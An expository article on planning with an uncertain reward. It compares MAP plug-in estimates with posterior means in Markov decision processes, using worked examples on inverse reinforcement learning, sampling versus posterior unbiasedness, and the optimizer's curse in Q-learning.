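# Planning with an unknown reward: single best estimates, posterior means and bias corrections

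## What it means to plan for a reward that is not observed

Planning with an unknown reward means choosing a course of action without directly observing the quantity to be maximised. The problem arises in robotics, medicine and statistics, wherever a planner must infer someone's preferences or a physical quantity from indirect evidence, such as past choices, questionnaire answers or a measurement that may be wrong. The planner can pick one estimate of the reward and treat it as true, which is called plug-in planning, or consider every reward the evidence leaves open and choose the course of action that does best on average across them. Comparing the two approaches requires a model of decisions over time, a way of turning evidence into probabilities, and a careful definition of "unbiased".

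### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. In their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) define it by a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, a distribution over starting states, and a reward, which is the number the agent collects for taking an action in a state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives a reward that arrives t steps from now the weight γ to the power t, so later rewards count for less.

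A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the simplest kind looks only at the current state. The value of a policy in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in that state and follows the policy from then on. Nobody has to add up that endless sum term by term, because the value of a state is tied to the values of the states that come after it. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy expresses the tie:

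V(s) = R(s) + γ × (average of V over the next states),

where R(s) is the reward for the action that the policy picks in s. There is one such equation for each state, so finding the values of a policy means solving a set of linear equations.

In an example with invented numbers, a machine is either good or worn. A good machine can only run, which earns 20 per step and leaves it worn at the next step with probability one half. The operator can keep running a worn machine, which earns 8 and leaves it worn, or repair it, which costs 1 and makes it good by the next step. The discount factor is 0.8.

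If the operator never repairs the machine, V(worn) = 8 + 0.8 × V(worn), which gives 40, and V(good) = 20 + 0.8 × (½ × V(good) + ½ × 40), which gives 60. If the operator always repairs a worn machine, V(worn) = −1 + 0.8 × V(good) and V(good) = 20 + 0.8 × (½ × V(good) + ½ × V(worn)). Solving these together gives 55 for worn and 70 for good, so repairing is better from either starting state.

The Bellman optimality equation can show that no other policy beats this one. It has the same form as the previous equation, except that the right-hand side takes the maximum over all available actions. In the worn state, repairing is worth −1 + 0.8 × 70 = 55, and running is worth 8 + 0.8 × 55 = 52. The maximum is 55, which matches the left-hand side, so the equation holds. The never-repair policy fails this check because repairing once and never again is worth −1 + 0.8 × 60 = 47, more than the 40 that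 the policy achieves. Policy iteration, one of the two standard algorithms for these problems, repeats this check. It computes the values of a policy, switches to any action that looks better, and stops when no switch helps.

### Latent rewards and the evidence for them

The calculation used a known reward. In many problems, only the rest of the model is known. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) uses separate names for a decision process with a reward and one without.

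A latent reward is one that an agent is meant to maximise but does not observe directly. For example, a driver may take the coast road although the motorway is ten minutes quicker. Her choice reflects how she weighs time, tolls, scenery and heavy traffic, but she has never stated those weights, so whoever programs a navigation system for her has to infer them from the routes she has driven. Similarly, a doctor treating a chronic illness may know fairly well how each drug affects symptoms and side effects, but not how much weight gain the patient would accept for a given amount of relief. The reward can also be latent when preferences are not in doubt, as when a robot is rewarded for a clean floor but its dirt sensor sometimes gives the wrong reading.

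Evidence of this sort rarely identifies a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with a four-state example from inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an expert who presumably pursues it. In one state, the expert's preferred action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. A high reward in any one of these three states would explain the expert's behaviour. They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning should output a probability distribution over rewards.

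Computing that distribution requires a prior, which is the probability of each possible reward before the data arrive, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible reward. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior, the probability of each reward given the data.

In the machine example, suppose the real cost of a repair is the disruption to the people who work around the machine, which the operator cannot see. The cost could be 2, 6 or 10, with equal prior probability. The staff let a repair pass without complaint with probability 0.8 if the cost is 2, 0.7 if it is 6, and 0.5 if it is 10. The operator repairs the machine once and hears no complaint. Because the prior is uniform, the posterior is proportional to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, which rescales to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The lowest cost is now the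 most likely, but the other two are still possible.

When the data are someone's choices, the likelihood must include a model of how that person chooses. Ramachandran and Amir use a Boltzmann likelihood, in which the expert picks an action with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. With α = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. With a very large α, the expert almost never errs. With α = 0, the choices are random and carry no information about the reward.

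### The mode, the mean and the loss that matters to a planner

Plug-in planning requires a single reward, and a posterior gives several candidates. Statisticians choose one by defining a loss function, which measures how bad it is to guess one value when another is true, and taking the guess with the lowest expected loss under the posterior.

If all wrong guesses are equally bad, no matter how close they are, the best guess is the most probable value, or mode. *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems* (2019) explains that this is maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation when the set of possibilities is discrete. The MAP estimate of the repair cost is 2. It has a 60% chance of being wrong, but every other guess is more likely to be wrong.

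Squared error treats a near miss more leniently than a wild one. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) derives the best guess by setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero, and the solution is the posterior mean. For the repair cost that is 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.4. As an all-or-nothing guess 5.4 is hopeless, since it is not among the three possible costs. Its expected squared error, though, is about 10, against 21.6 for the MAP estimate. (Absolute error leads to the median, which here is 6.)

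The argument for the mode is weaker when the unknown can take any value in a continuous range. Every exact guess is then wrong with probability one, so textbooks count a guess as right if it falls within a small distance of the truth, and let that distance shrink to zero. Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, show that the best guess need not tend to the mode as the distance shrinks, contrary to the usual claim. Their counterexample is a posterior density with a sharp spike at zero, its single highest point, and an endless row of flat-topped bumps further out, each slightly lower than the spike. A narrow window centred on one of the bumps can contain more probability than the same window centred on the spike, because the density falls away immediately on both sides of the spike. They construct a sequence of ever narrower windows for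 which the best guess never comes near zero. The textbook result does hold under an extra condition on the shape of the posterior, so the problem concerns strange densities more than everyday ones. Ramachandran and Amir raise the more practical concern that posteriors over rewards typically have several peaks, in which case the highest peak may represent the whole distribution less well than the mean does.

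The posterior mean reward is the average of the reward over the posterior, which can differ from the reward at the average parameter value. If the cost of a repair is the square of the hours lost, and the hours lost are equally likely to be 1 or 3, then the average cost is 5, while the cost at the average of 2 hours is 4.

An error in the estimated reward matters to a planner only if it leads to a worse policy. The loss is then the value that the best policy would have achieved under the true reward, minus the value that the chosen policy achieves under it. Ramachandran and Amir call this policy loss.

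In the machine example, the two measures differ sharply. With everything else fixed, repairing and never repairing are equally good at a repair cost of 8, so the decision depends only on whether the cost is above or below 8. An operator who estimates the cost at 6 when it is really 2 is off by 4 but loses nothing, because repairing is right either way. If the cost is really 10, the same estimate is also off by 4, but the operator repairs when it would be better not to and loses about 4.3 units of value each time the calculation starts from a worn machine. With the posterior above, the MAP estimate of 2 and the mean of 5.4 are both below 8, so they lead to the same policy.

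It makes sense to plan with the posterior mean reward because the value of a plan fixed in advance is linear in the reward, so the mean reward gives the plan's correct average value. The mean also minimises squared error, but that by itself is no reason to plan with it.

### Two senses of "unbiased"

People who argue for one estimate over another often call theirs unbiased, and the word has two meanings. An estimator is sampling-unbiased if it is correct on average over repeated data sets, with the true reward held fixed. It is posterior-unbiased if it is correct on average over the rewards still possible, with the data held fixed. Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, set the two conditions next to each other, and for a reward they come to this:

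- sampling-unbiased: E[estimate | reward] = reward, for every possible reward;
- posterior-unbiased: E[reward | data] = estimate, for every possible data set.

The second condition is the definition of the posterior mean. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) work out both conditions in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* for an unknown quantity with a normal prior centred on zero and a reading with normal noise. If the prior and the noise both have variance 1, the posterior mean is half the reading. The table compares the raw reading with the posterior mean, first for a true reward of 2 and then for a reading of 2.

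| Estimate | True reward is 2, readings vary | Reading is 2, possible rewards vary |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | averages 2: no bias | is 2, rewards average 1: too high by 1 |
| Posterior mean | averages 1: too low by 1 | is 1, rewards average 1: no bias |

Both columns are correct. The raw reading overshoots in the right-hand column because rewards near 2 are uncommon under this prior, while rewards near zero are common. A reading of 2 therefore comes more often from a middling reward that noise pushed up than from a very high reward that noise pushed down. No estimator is unbiased in both columns unless it never errs.

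Someone designing a sensor needs the sampling sense to judge whether it will read correctly on average for a reward of a given size. The posterior sense is the relevant one for someone who must act on a reading, because they want to know what the reward is likely to be given that reading.

Whether an estimate has sampling bias depends on what the investigator would have done with data that never occurred. Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, give an example from medical statistics in which two investigators measure the effect of a treatment. Investigator A always collects ten observations. Investigator B plans to stop after five if their average exceeds a threshold. In the simulation, the average stays below the threshold, so B continues and ends up with the same data as A. The plain average is still sampling-unbiased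 for A but not for B, because B's plan would, over many repetitions, overstate the effect by stopping early when the first results happened to be high.

The posterior mean avoids this but depends on the prior. With the same prior, both investigators get a posterior mean of 0.89. Kristensen and Parner then give B a prior in which the choice of threshold carries information about the size of the effect, and B's posterior mean rises to 1.62. The true effect in the simulation was 2, though one simulated data set can hardly show which prior is better. Kristensen and Parner also explain what posterior-unbiased means in terms of frequencies. If we draw many true values from the prior, draw data for each, and keep only the cases whose data match the data in hand, the true values in those cases average out to the posterior mean. If the prior is badly wrong, that average describes an imaginary population,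 and the estimate can be far off in the real one.

More data narrows the gap between the two kinds of estimate. In the example with variances of 1, the posterior mean after n readings is n/(n + 1) times their average, which is half the average after one reading and 99% of it after ninety-nine. Noorbaloochi and Meeden prove more generally that the posterior mean and an average of sampling-unbiased estimates converge as the sample grows. A doctor with one completed questionnaire, or a programmer with a dozen recorded car journeys, is still far from that limit.

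## A route with an unknown cost: how the most probable reward misleads

In another invented example, a delivery van makes the same trip every day, either over a mountain road or by a detour. The detour costs 1.2 per trip in fuel and time. The road costs exp(z) per trip, where z is the roughness of the surface, so each extra unit of z multiplies the cost by about 2.7. The reward is minus the cost. The planner cannot observe z, and its posterior for z given the evidence is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. It must choose one route permanently, never sees the costs, and discounts each later trip by a factor of 0.9.

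The most probable value of z is 0, which corresponds to a cost of 1. A planner who plugs in that value sends the van over the road. A planner who instead uses the most probable cost, 0.37, finds the road even more attractive. But the road's average cost is 1.65, which is 0.45 more than the detour. A cost of 1 per trip adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 over the van's discounted lifetime, so both planners lose an average of 4.5 compared with taking the detour. The first planner expects a lifetime cost of 10 and the second expects 3.7, but the average is 16.5.

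All this assumes that the average cost is the right number to compare with the detour's cost. That may seem obvious for one road, but it is less so when a policy passes through many states whose rewards are all uncertain. A short proof covers that case too.

### Why the average reward is enough

For a fixed policy, let V be the list of the values of all states, r the list of their rewards, and P the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The Bellman equations then become a single equation, V = r + γPV, and solving it for V gives

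V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. Each of its rows contains the expected number of visits to each state from a given start, with later visits discounted. In the machine example, an operator who starts with a worn machine and always repairs can expect 2.86 discounted visits to the good state and 2.14 to the worn one. Multiplying these by the rewards of 20 and −1 gives 55, as before. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar count of transitions, called the occupancy measure, to split the evaluation of a policy into two steps. The step from the policy to its visits does not involve the reward, and the step from visits to value is linear in the reward.

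Now suppose the reward is uncertain. The visit counts are the same under every possible reward, so averaging over the posterior gives

E[V] = (I − γP)⁻¹ E[r].

The average value of a policy is its value under the posterior mean reward. This holds even if the rewards of different states are correlated or the same unknown affects every step, as z does for the van, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

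The machine example confirms this. The repair cost was 2, 6 or 10 with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the always-repair policy is worth 52.9, 44.3 or 35.7 respectively from the worn state. Weighted by these probabilities, the values average 45.6, which is also the policy's value at the mean cost of 5.4. Using the MAP cost of 2 overstates the policy's expected value by 7.3.

Ramachandran and Amir use the linearity to find the policy with the lowest expected policy loss. The loss is the gap between the best achievable value and the policy's own value. The planner's choice does not affect the best achievable value, so minimising the expected loss means maximising the expected value. The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward is a single policy that does this from every starting state, so the planner can solve one ordinary decision problem instead of weighing every policy against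 every possible reward. The appendix to *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains the same argument for Bayesian regret, another name for the expected policy loss.

Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem slightly more broadly than their proof supports. They list the losses from all starting states, measure the size of the list with a norm, and claim that the mean-reward policy minimises the expected size for every p-norm. The claim holds for p = 1, where the size is the sum of the losses, but can fail for p = 2, where it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose there are two starting states and two equally likely rewards. The mean-reward policy loses 0 and 2 from the two states under one reward, and 2 and 0 under the other. A rival policy loses nothing under the first reward, and 2 and 2.1 under the second. The mean-reward policy has the lower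 expected sum, 2 against 2.05, but with p = 2 its expected size is 2, against 1.45 for the rival. The rival does better with p = 2 because its losses occur together under one reward, and the norm of the two losses is less than their sum. The flaw hardly affects planning, because a planner starts in one state, or in a random state with known probabilities, so the loss to minimise is a single loss or a weighted sum. In their own experiments, Ramachandran and Amir measure policy loss with p = 1.

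The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) proves that the optimal value is convex, because it is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each policy. Solving the problem separately for each possible reward and averaging the optimal values therefore tends to give a number that is too high. For the worn machine this average is 46.6, but no policy available to the operator is worth more than 45.6 on average. The operator could expect 46.6 only by learning the repair cost before choosing a policy.

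### What the proof takes for granted

The proof holds P fixed while averaging over r, so the planner must know the transitions. It also compares only policies that choose actions from the state alone, and a driver who saw the first bill could do better by switching to the detour if the bill was high. Finally, it judges policies only by their average, which is wrong for a planner who would accept a higher average cost to avoid a ruinous one.

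The posterior mean must also exist. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to infinite state spaces. They assume bounded rewards and returns so that they can swap the order of averaging over rewards and paths. The cost of the mountain road has no upper bound, but its average is finite, which is enough for the swap. If z had a Student's t distribution, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails, the average cost would be infinite. The most probable z would still be 0, so the plug-in planner would still take the road.

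The hardest condition to meet is that the posterior is correct, including its assumptions about how the observed person plans. Suppose a driver takes a reward of 5 now and gives up one of 10 two steps later. If her discount factor is 0.5, she is right to do so, since the later reward is worth only 2.5 to her now. An observer who believes her discount factor is 0.9 would conclude that she values the later reward at less than 6.2. Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors about the discount factor or the transitions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Averaging over the posterior does not correct these errors, because every reward in it was inferred under the same wrong assumption.

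Researchers disagree somewhat about how to measure such errors. Schwarzer and colleagues cite Hong and others (2023), who showed that with continuous actions, tiny errors in the model of behaviour can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the ordinary distance between two reward functions, because rewards that are close by this measure can be very different and distant ones can be very similar. Their objection is a good one for planning, since the operator who put the repair cost at 6 when it was 2 lost nothing, and distance alone is therefore a poor guide to how much an error harms the plan.

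Schwarzer and colleagues do without an explicit model of behaviour by training a neural network to predict a state's reward from recordings of how someone behaved in tasks with known rewards. A planner who cannot model human error may still be able to collect recordings that include it. The training minimises squared error, so the ideal prediction is the posterior mean. They prove that, as the number of training tasks grows, the policies planned with the network's output approach the best possible ones given the behaviour. The proof assumes that training finds the best overall fit, that the network is flexible enough to represent the posterior mean, and that the training data cover every state the agent can reach. People must also behave in the new task as they did in the training tasks.

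### Skew

The mountain road has a lower cost than the detour with probability 0.57, so the plug-in planners are right more often than not. Their choice lowers the cost of a trip by 0.60 on average when it is right and raises it by 1.86 when it is wrong. The cost distribution is skewed, with a long tail of individually unlikely high costs that raise the mean but don't affect the mode.

As the planner's uncertainty about the road grows, the most probable cost falls and the mean cost rises. If z has standard deviation σ, the most probable cost is exp(−σ²) and the mean cost is exp(σ²/2). With σ = 0.5 these are 0.78 and 1.13, both below 1.2, so taking the road is correct. With σ = 2 they are 0.02 and 7.39. The plug-in starts to give the wrong answer at σ = 0.60, where the mean cost reaches 1.2.

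Skew can also make a planner too cautious. If the van earned exp(z) on the road and could earn a sure 1.2 elsewhere, a planner who used the mode would turn down the road and give up the same 0.45 per trip.

### The choice of scale

The most probable cost of the road also depends on the scale used to measure it. Converting from euros to cents multiplies the mode by 100, so it still represents the same cost. A nonlinear change, such as taking logarithms, moves the mode to a different cost, because density is probability per unit of the scale. An interval of the log cost z from −0.05 to 0.05 has a probability of 0.040 and covers costs from 0.95 to 1.05. An equally wide interval around z = −1 has a lower probability, 0.024, but covers only costs from 0.35 to 0.39. This range is so much narrower that the density of the cost is higher there.

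The planner could also describe the road by the number of trips it allows per unit of cost, which is exp(−z). The table shows the estimates from each scale, converted back into a cost.

| Scale | Cost implied by the mode | Cost implied by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Roughness, z | 1 | 1 |
| Cost per trip, exp(z) | 0.37 | 1.65 |
| Trips per unit of cost, exp(−z) | 2.72 | 0.61 |

The beliefs about the road are the same in all three rows. The mode in the last row happens to favour the detour, but only because of the scale chosen. On the scale of cost raised to the power k, the mode corresponds to a cost of exp(−k), so every positive cost is the most probable one on some scale.

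Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) show in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* that this holds for models in general. Re-expressing a parameter on a new scale multiplies its density by a factor, the Jacobian, that depends on how much the new scale stretches or squeezes the old one. The scale can be chosen to make this factor infinite at any value, for example by cubing the distance from it, and that value then becomes the MAP estimate whatever the data. In a milder demonstration, they fit a curve to noisy data as a weighted sum of simple bumps, with a prior that favours small weights. When they describe the same model by the reciprocals of the weights, the MAP estimate no longer favours small weights, and the fitted curve becomes less smooth.

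*Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* (Jermyn, 2005) and *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) both make the mode independent of the scale by measuring density against a geometric distance that stays the same when the parameter is re-expressed. For the road, a natural choice is to treat equal percentage changes in cost as equally large, which puts the mode at a cost of 1 on every scale. Maximum likelihood, which picks the value under which the data are most probable and uses no prior, is also consistent across scales, as *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) points out. If the evidence about the road were a single reading of z = 0, the maximum likelihood cost would also be 1 on every scale. With either estimate, the van still takes the road.

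Qiu and colleagues consider another remedy, looking for the most probable function instead of the most probable parameters. Their version improved predictions in some of their experiments, but they also find that the most probable function is not necessarily closer to the average function than the one given by the most probable parameters. For the road, it is further away if density is measured on the scale of the cost itself. The most probable cost is then 0.37, while the most probable parameters give a cost of 1 and the average cost is 1.65.

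The last column of the table shows that the mean also depends on the scale, and *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) raises this as an objection to posterior means as well as to MAP estimates. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to describe a parameter. But a planner has a reason to prefer the cost row, because the costs of the trips add up to the total and the roughness values do not. The mean cost is 1.65 whether the planner computes it from the distribution of z or from the distribution of the cost. The result differs only if the planner averages some other quantity and then converts that average into a cost.

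### A reward that is nonlinear in its parameter

The distribution of z has no skew, and its mode, median and mean are all 0, so 0 is a sound estimate of the roughness. It still leads to the wrong choice, because an increase in z raises the cost by more than an equal decrease lowers it. A z of 1 raises the cost from 1 to 2.72, while a z of −1 lowers it only to 0.37, and the average of the two is 1.54.

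A planner who wants to keep a point estimate can correct for this by adding half the curvature of the cost function times the variance of z. The curvature at z = 0 and the variance are both 1, so the corrected cost is 1.5. That is still below the true mean of 1.65 but high enough to change the decision.

The alternative is to draw many values from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir do this with a random walk through the space of possible rewards to approximate the posterior mean. With a parameter such as z, the planner has to convert each draw into a cost before averaging, because averaging the draws of z first only recovers the cost of 1. A skewed cost also requires many draws. The standard deviation of the road's cost is 2.16, so the average of 100 independent draws is typically off by 0.22, about half the gap between the road and the detour. With 10,000 draws, the typical error falls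 to 0.02.

### When the single guess does no harm

If the reward is linear in its parameters, the mean parameters give the mean reward. If the posterior is also symmetric with a single peak, the peak is at the mean, so planning with the MAP estimate is the same as planning with the posterior mean. For example, if the cost were 2 + z instead of exp(z), every estimate in this section would give 2, except those on nonlinear scales.

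A posterior can easily become asymmetric when the evidence is someone's choices. Suppose the weight a driver gives to scenery has a standard normal prior, and she always chooses the route she prefers. If she takes the scenic route when everything else is equal, the weight must be positive, so the posterior is the right half of the bell curve, with its peak at 0 and its mean at 0.80. A planner who uses the peak would conclude that she does not care about scenery.

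Multiplying every reward in the posterior by the same positive number does not change how the policies rank, but using different multipliers can. Suppose a customer prefers the road by 1 point with probability 0.6 and the detour by 1 point with probability 0.4. The mean favours the road by 0.2. If the planner doubles only the second reward, the best policy under that reward stays the same, but the mean now favours the detour by 0.2. Ramachandran and Amir overlook a related problem. They prove that their random walk converges quickly if the range of the rewards shrinks as the number of states grows, and they say this is no real restriction because the mean can be scaled back up afterwards. Scaling up at the end is harmless, but shrinking the rewards at the start, with α unchanged, makes the expert's choices look noisier and so alters the posterior.

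Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless if the process never ends, because it raises the value of every policy by the constant divided by 1 − γ. It can do harm when the agent decides when to stop. If each delivery loses 0.2, the van should stay in the garage, but an error of +0.5 per delivery makes the loss look like a gain of 0.3, so the van never stops. This error can arise when rewards are learned from comparisons between stretches of behaviour of equal length, because such comparisons cannot reveal the constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains this problem and suggests treating the end of the task as a state that the agent never leaves and that always has a reward of 0, and including stretches that reach this state in the data. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) recommends the same step.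 The step assumes that people see the time after the task as worth nothing, which is doubtful if finishing early frees the van for other work.

A less obvious harmless error is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward for each move. Over an endless path these additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so their ranking is unchanged. If a path ends, the discounted potential of its last state remains, and the agent may favour endings with a high potential. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), the guarantee holds if the process is endless or always ends in a state with zero potential, but not for tasks with endings in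 general. A change of environment can also make a harmless error harmful. Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity left by the standard models of behaviour does not matter if the planner uses the learned reward in the environment where it was learned, but they find no such guarantee for new environments.

Other kinds of error are harmless if they don't change the best policy. Choi and Kim describe the rewards for which a given policy is optimal as a region bounded by linear inequalities. For the detour, that region contains every road cost of 1.2 or more. The mean cost of 1.65 is in the region, so an estimate of 50 leads to the same choice as the exact mean, but an estimate of 1.1 does not.

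Where the boundary is unknown, Schwarzer and colleagues bound the loss. If an estimated reward is within δ of the posterior mean reward in every state, planning with it loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) on average. The factor of 2 allows for overrating the chosen policy and underrating the best one by δ at every step. If one policy beats all others by more than this amount, the error does not change which policy is best. For the van, the plug-in cost of 1 is off by 0.65, so the bound is 13. The actual loss of 4.5 is much smaller, because the detour's cost is known exactly and the first 0.2 of the error only makes the road's cost equal to the detour's.

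## Choosing the best of many noisy estimates: the optimizer's curse

The planners who sent the van over the mountain road used the most probable cost where they needed the average. An estimate that is right on average can also mislead a planner who compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the van's operator tries ten new routes once each. Each reading is the route's true reward per trip plus an error that averages zero, so every reading is sampling-unbiased. The route with the highest reading is probably a good one, but the error in its reading was probably positive too. On average, its later trips will earn less than the trial did.

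In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) study this effect in decision analysis. The effect is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

### The theorem and the convexity behind it

Smith and Winkler consider n options with true values μ(1), …, μ(n) and estimates V(1), …, V(n). The true values are what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would give. The estimates might come from a $50,000 consulting study when working out the true values would cost millions. Each estimate is sampling-unbiased, and the decision maker picks the option i* with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler prove that the expected disappointment, E[V(i*) − μ(i*)], is never negative.

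Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their examples and gives a short proof. Let b be the option that is truly best. Then V(i*) is at least V(b), because i* has the highest estimate, and μ(i*) is at most μ(b), because b has the highest true value. So V(i*) − μ(i*) is at least V(b) − μ(b). Since the noise doesn't affect which option is b, V(b) − μ(b) averages zero, so V(i*) − μ(i*) averages at least zero.

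The bias also follows from the convexity of the maximum. If two routes are both worth 0 and their readings are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the higher reading is +1 in three cases out of four. It averages ½, although each reading averages 0. A low reading on one route cannot cancel a high reading on the other, because the maximum ignores it. In general, the maximum of several averages is at most the average of the maximum (Jensen's inequality), so

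E[max V(i)] ≥ max E[V(i)] = max μ(i).

The same convexity made the average of the optimal values too high for the worn machine. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) shows that noise biases the highest estimate upward unless every truly best option is certain to have that estimate.

The disappointment arises because the highest estimate exceeds the value of the best option on average, and because the option with that estimate may not be the best one.

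With independent normal errors of standard deviation 1 and equal true values, Smith and Winkler find an expected disappointment of 0.85 for three options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. It falls when the true values are further apart. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, they originally reported 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54. The original figure matches only the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds the highest true value. It omits the average loss of 0.32 from sometimes picking the wrong option, which happens 27% of the time.

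Correlation between the errors changes the size of the bias. If the readings of ±1 for the two routes always err in the same direction, the higher reading averages 0 and the bias disappears. If they always err in opposite directions, the higher reading is always +1. Smith and Winkler expect positive correlation in practice because the estimates for different options often share inputs. For example, an error in the assumed price of fuel would shift the estimates for all ten routes together.

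### Why posterior means remove the disappointment

Now suppose that the true rewards of the ten routes follow a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the errors also have variance 1. The readings then have variance 2, so the highest of the ten averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. The posterior mean is again half the reading, so for the winner it averages 1.09, which equals the winner's average true reward. Statisticians call this pull towards the prior mean "shrinkage".

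As a general remedy, Smith and Winkler propose putting a prior on the true values, updating it with the estimates, and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. The expected disappointment is then zero, because whichever option is chosen, its expected true value given all the estimates is its posterior mean. The choice depends only on those estimates, so knowing which option was chosen adds no further information.

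The guarantee holds on average over the prior. If all ten true rewards are 0, the highest reading averages 1.54 and its posterior mean averages 0.77, which is too high. When the true rewards are unusually far apart, the posterior mean for the winning route is too low on average, which offsets these overestimates.

Shrinkage changes the forecast for the ten routes but not the choice, because it halves every reading. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about a related problem in decision trees, describes the curse as an overoptimistic estimate of value rather than a bad decision. That is true when all the estimates are equally noisy, but unequal noise can make the decision wrong too.

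Suppose route A has a reading of 3 with noise variance 4, and route B has a reading of 2 with noise variance 0.25. With the same prior as before, the posterior mean is the reading divided by 1 plus the noise variance:

- route A: 3/(1 + 4) = 0.6;
- route B: 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6.

An operator who relies on the raw readings picks A and loses 1 per trip on average. Route B is better with probability 0.84. Noisy options are more likely to produce extreme readings, so choosing by the raw reading favours the options the planner knows least about.

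### Why no estimate can be unbiased in both senses

An estimate can be both sampling-unbiased and posterior-unbiased only if it is never wrong. To prove this, let θ be the reward and T the estimate, both with finite variance.

If T is sampling-unbiased, then E[T | θ] = θ. Multiplying both sides by θ and averaging gives E[θT] = E[θ²]. If T is also posterior-unbiased, then E[θ | data] = T, and multiplying by T and averaging gives E[θT] = E[T²]. The expected squared error is therefore

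E[(T − θ)²] = E[T²] − 2E[θT] + E[θ²] = 0,

so T equals θ with probability one.

Sampling-unbiased estimates vary more than the true rewards because they include noise, while posterior means vary less because they leave out the part of the reward that can't be inferred from the data. For the ten routes, the variance is 2 for the readings, 1 for the true rewards and 0.5 for the posterior means.

Noorbaloochi and Meeden express the expected squared error of the posterior mean in terms of its sampling bias. The error equals the true reward times the amount by which the estimate falls short on average, averaged over the prior. The sampling bias therefore shrinks to zero only as the uncertainty does. For a route with true reward θ, the shortfall is θ/2, and the average of θ × θ/2 is ½, which is the posterior variance.

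Bickel and Blackwell, in *A Note on Bayes Estimates*, extend the result to other loss functions and give counterexamples showing where it fails. The result also depends on the prior. Consonni and Veronese, in *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors*, state it for proper priors, whose total probability is one, and then examine improper ones. A flat prior over all real numbers is improper, and with normal noise it makes the posterior mean equal to the raw reading. The reading is then unbiased in both senses even though it has error. An operator who uses raw readings as estimates therefore acts as if, before any reading, a route were as likely to earn a million per trip as 1.

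### The maximum in the Bellman equation

The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so unbiased reward estimates give an unbiased estimate of its value. The Bellman optimality equation reintroduces the optimizer's curse because it takes a maximum over noisy estimates. If the ten routes are equally good and the operator plans to use the apparent winner every day, the readings overstate the reward by 1.54 per trip on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total is 15.4 over the van's lifetime. Planning with posterior mean rewards avoids the problem because the value computed for the chosen policy is its expected value.

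The decision trees in the 2026 post have the same structure. Chance first puts the decision maker in one of several situations, and they then choose between two options with uncertain payoffs. Taking the higher estimated payoff in each situation and averaging the results overstates the tree's value. A Markov decision process also alternates between chance events and choices, but for many more steps.

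Q-learning, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning, takes the maximum while it is still collecting data. It keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After each step it observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves the old entry part of the way towards a new target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The size of the move is the learning rate. The highest entry for s′ tends to be too high, and this makes the entry for s too high. That entry then enters the targets for the states before s, where the algorithm takes another maximum. If each maximum adds an average error of b, the errors build up to γb/(1 − γ), which is 9b with a discount factor of 0.9 and 19b with 0.95.

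*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrates this with roulette. The player can make any of 170 bets of $1, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which pays $0. Walking away is the best action. Every bet leads back to the same table, and the discount factor is 0.95. After 100,000 trials with a learning rate of 1/n at the nth update, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67.

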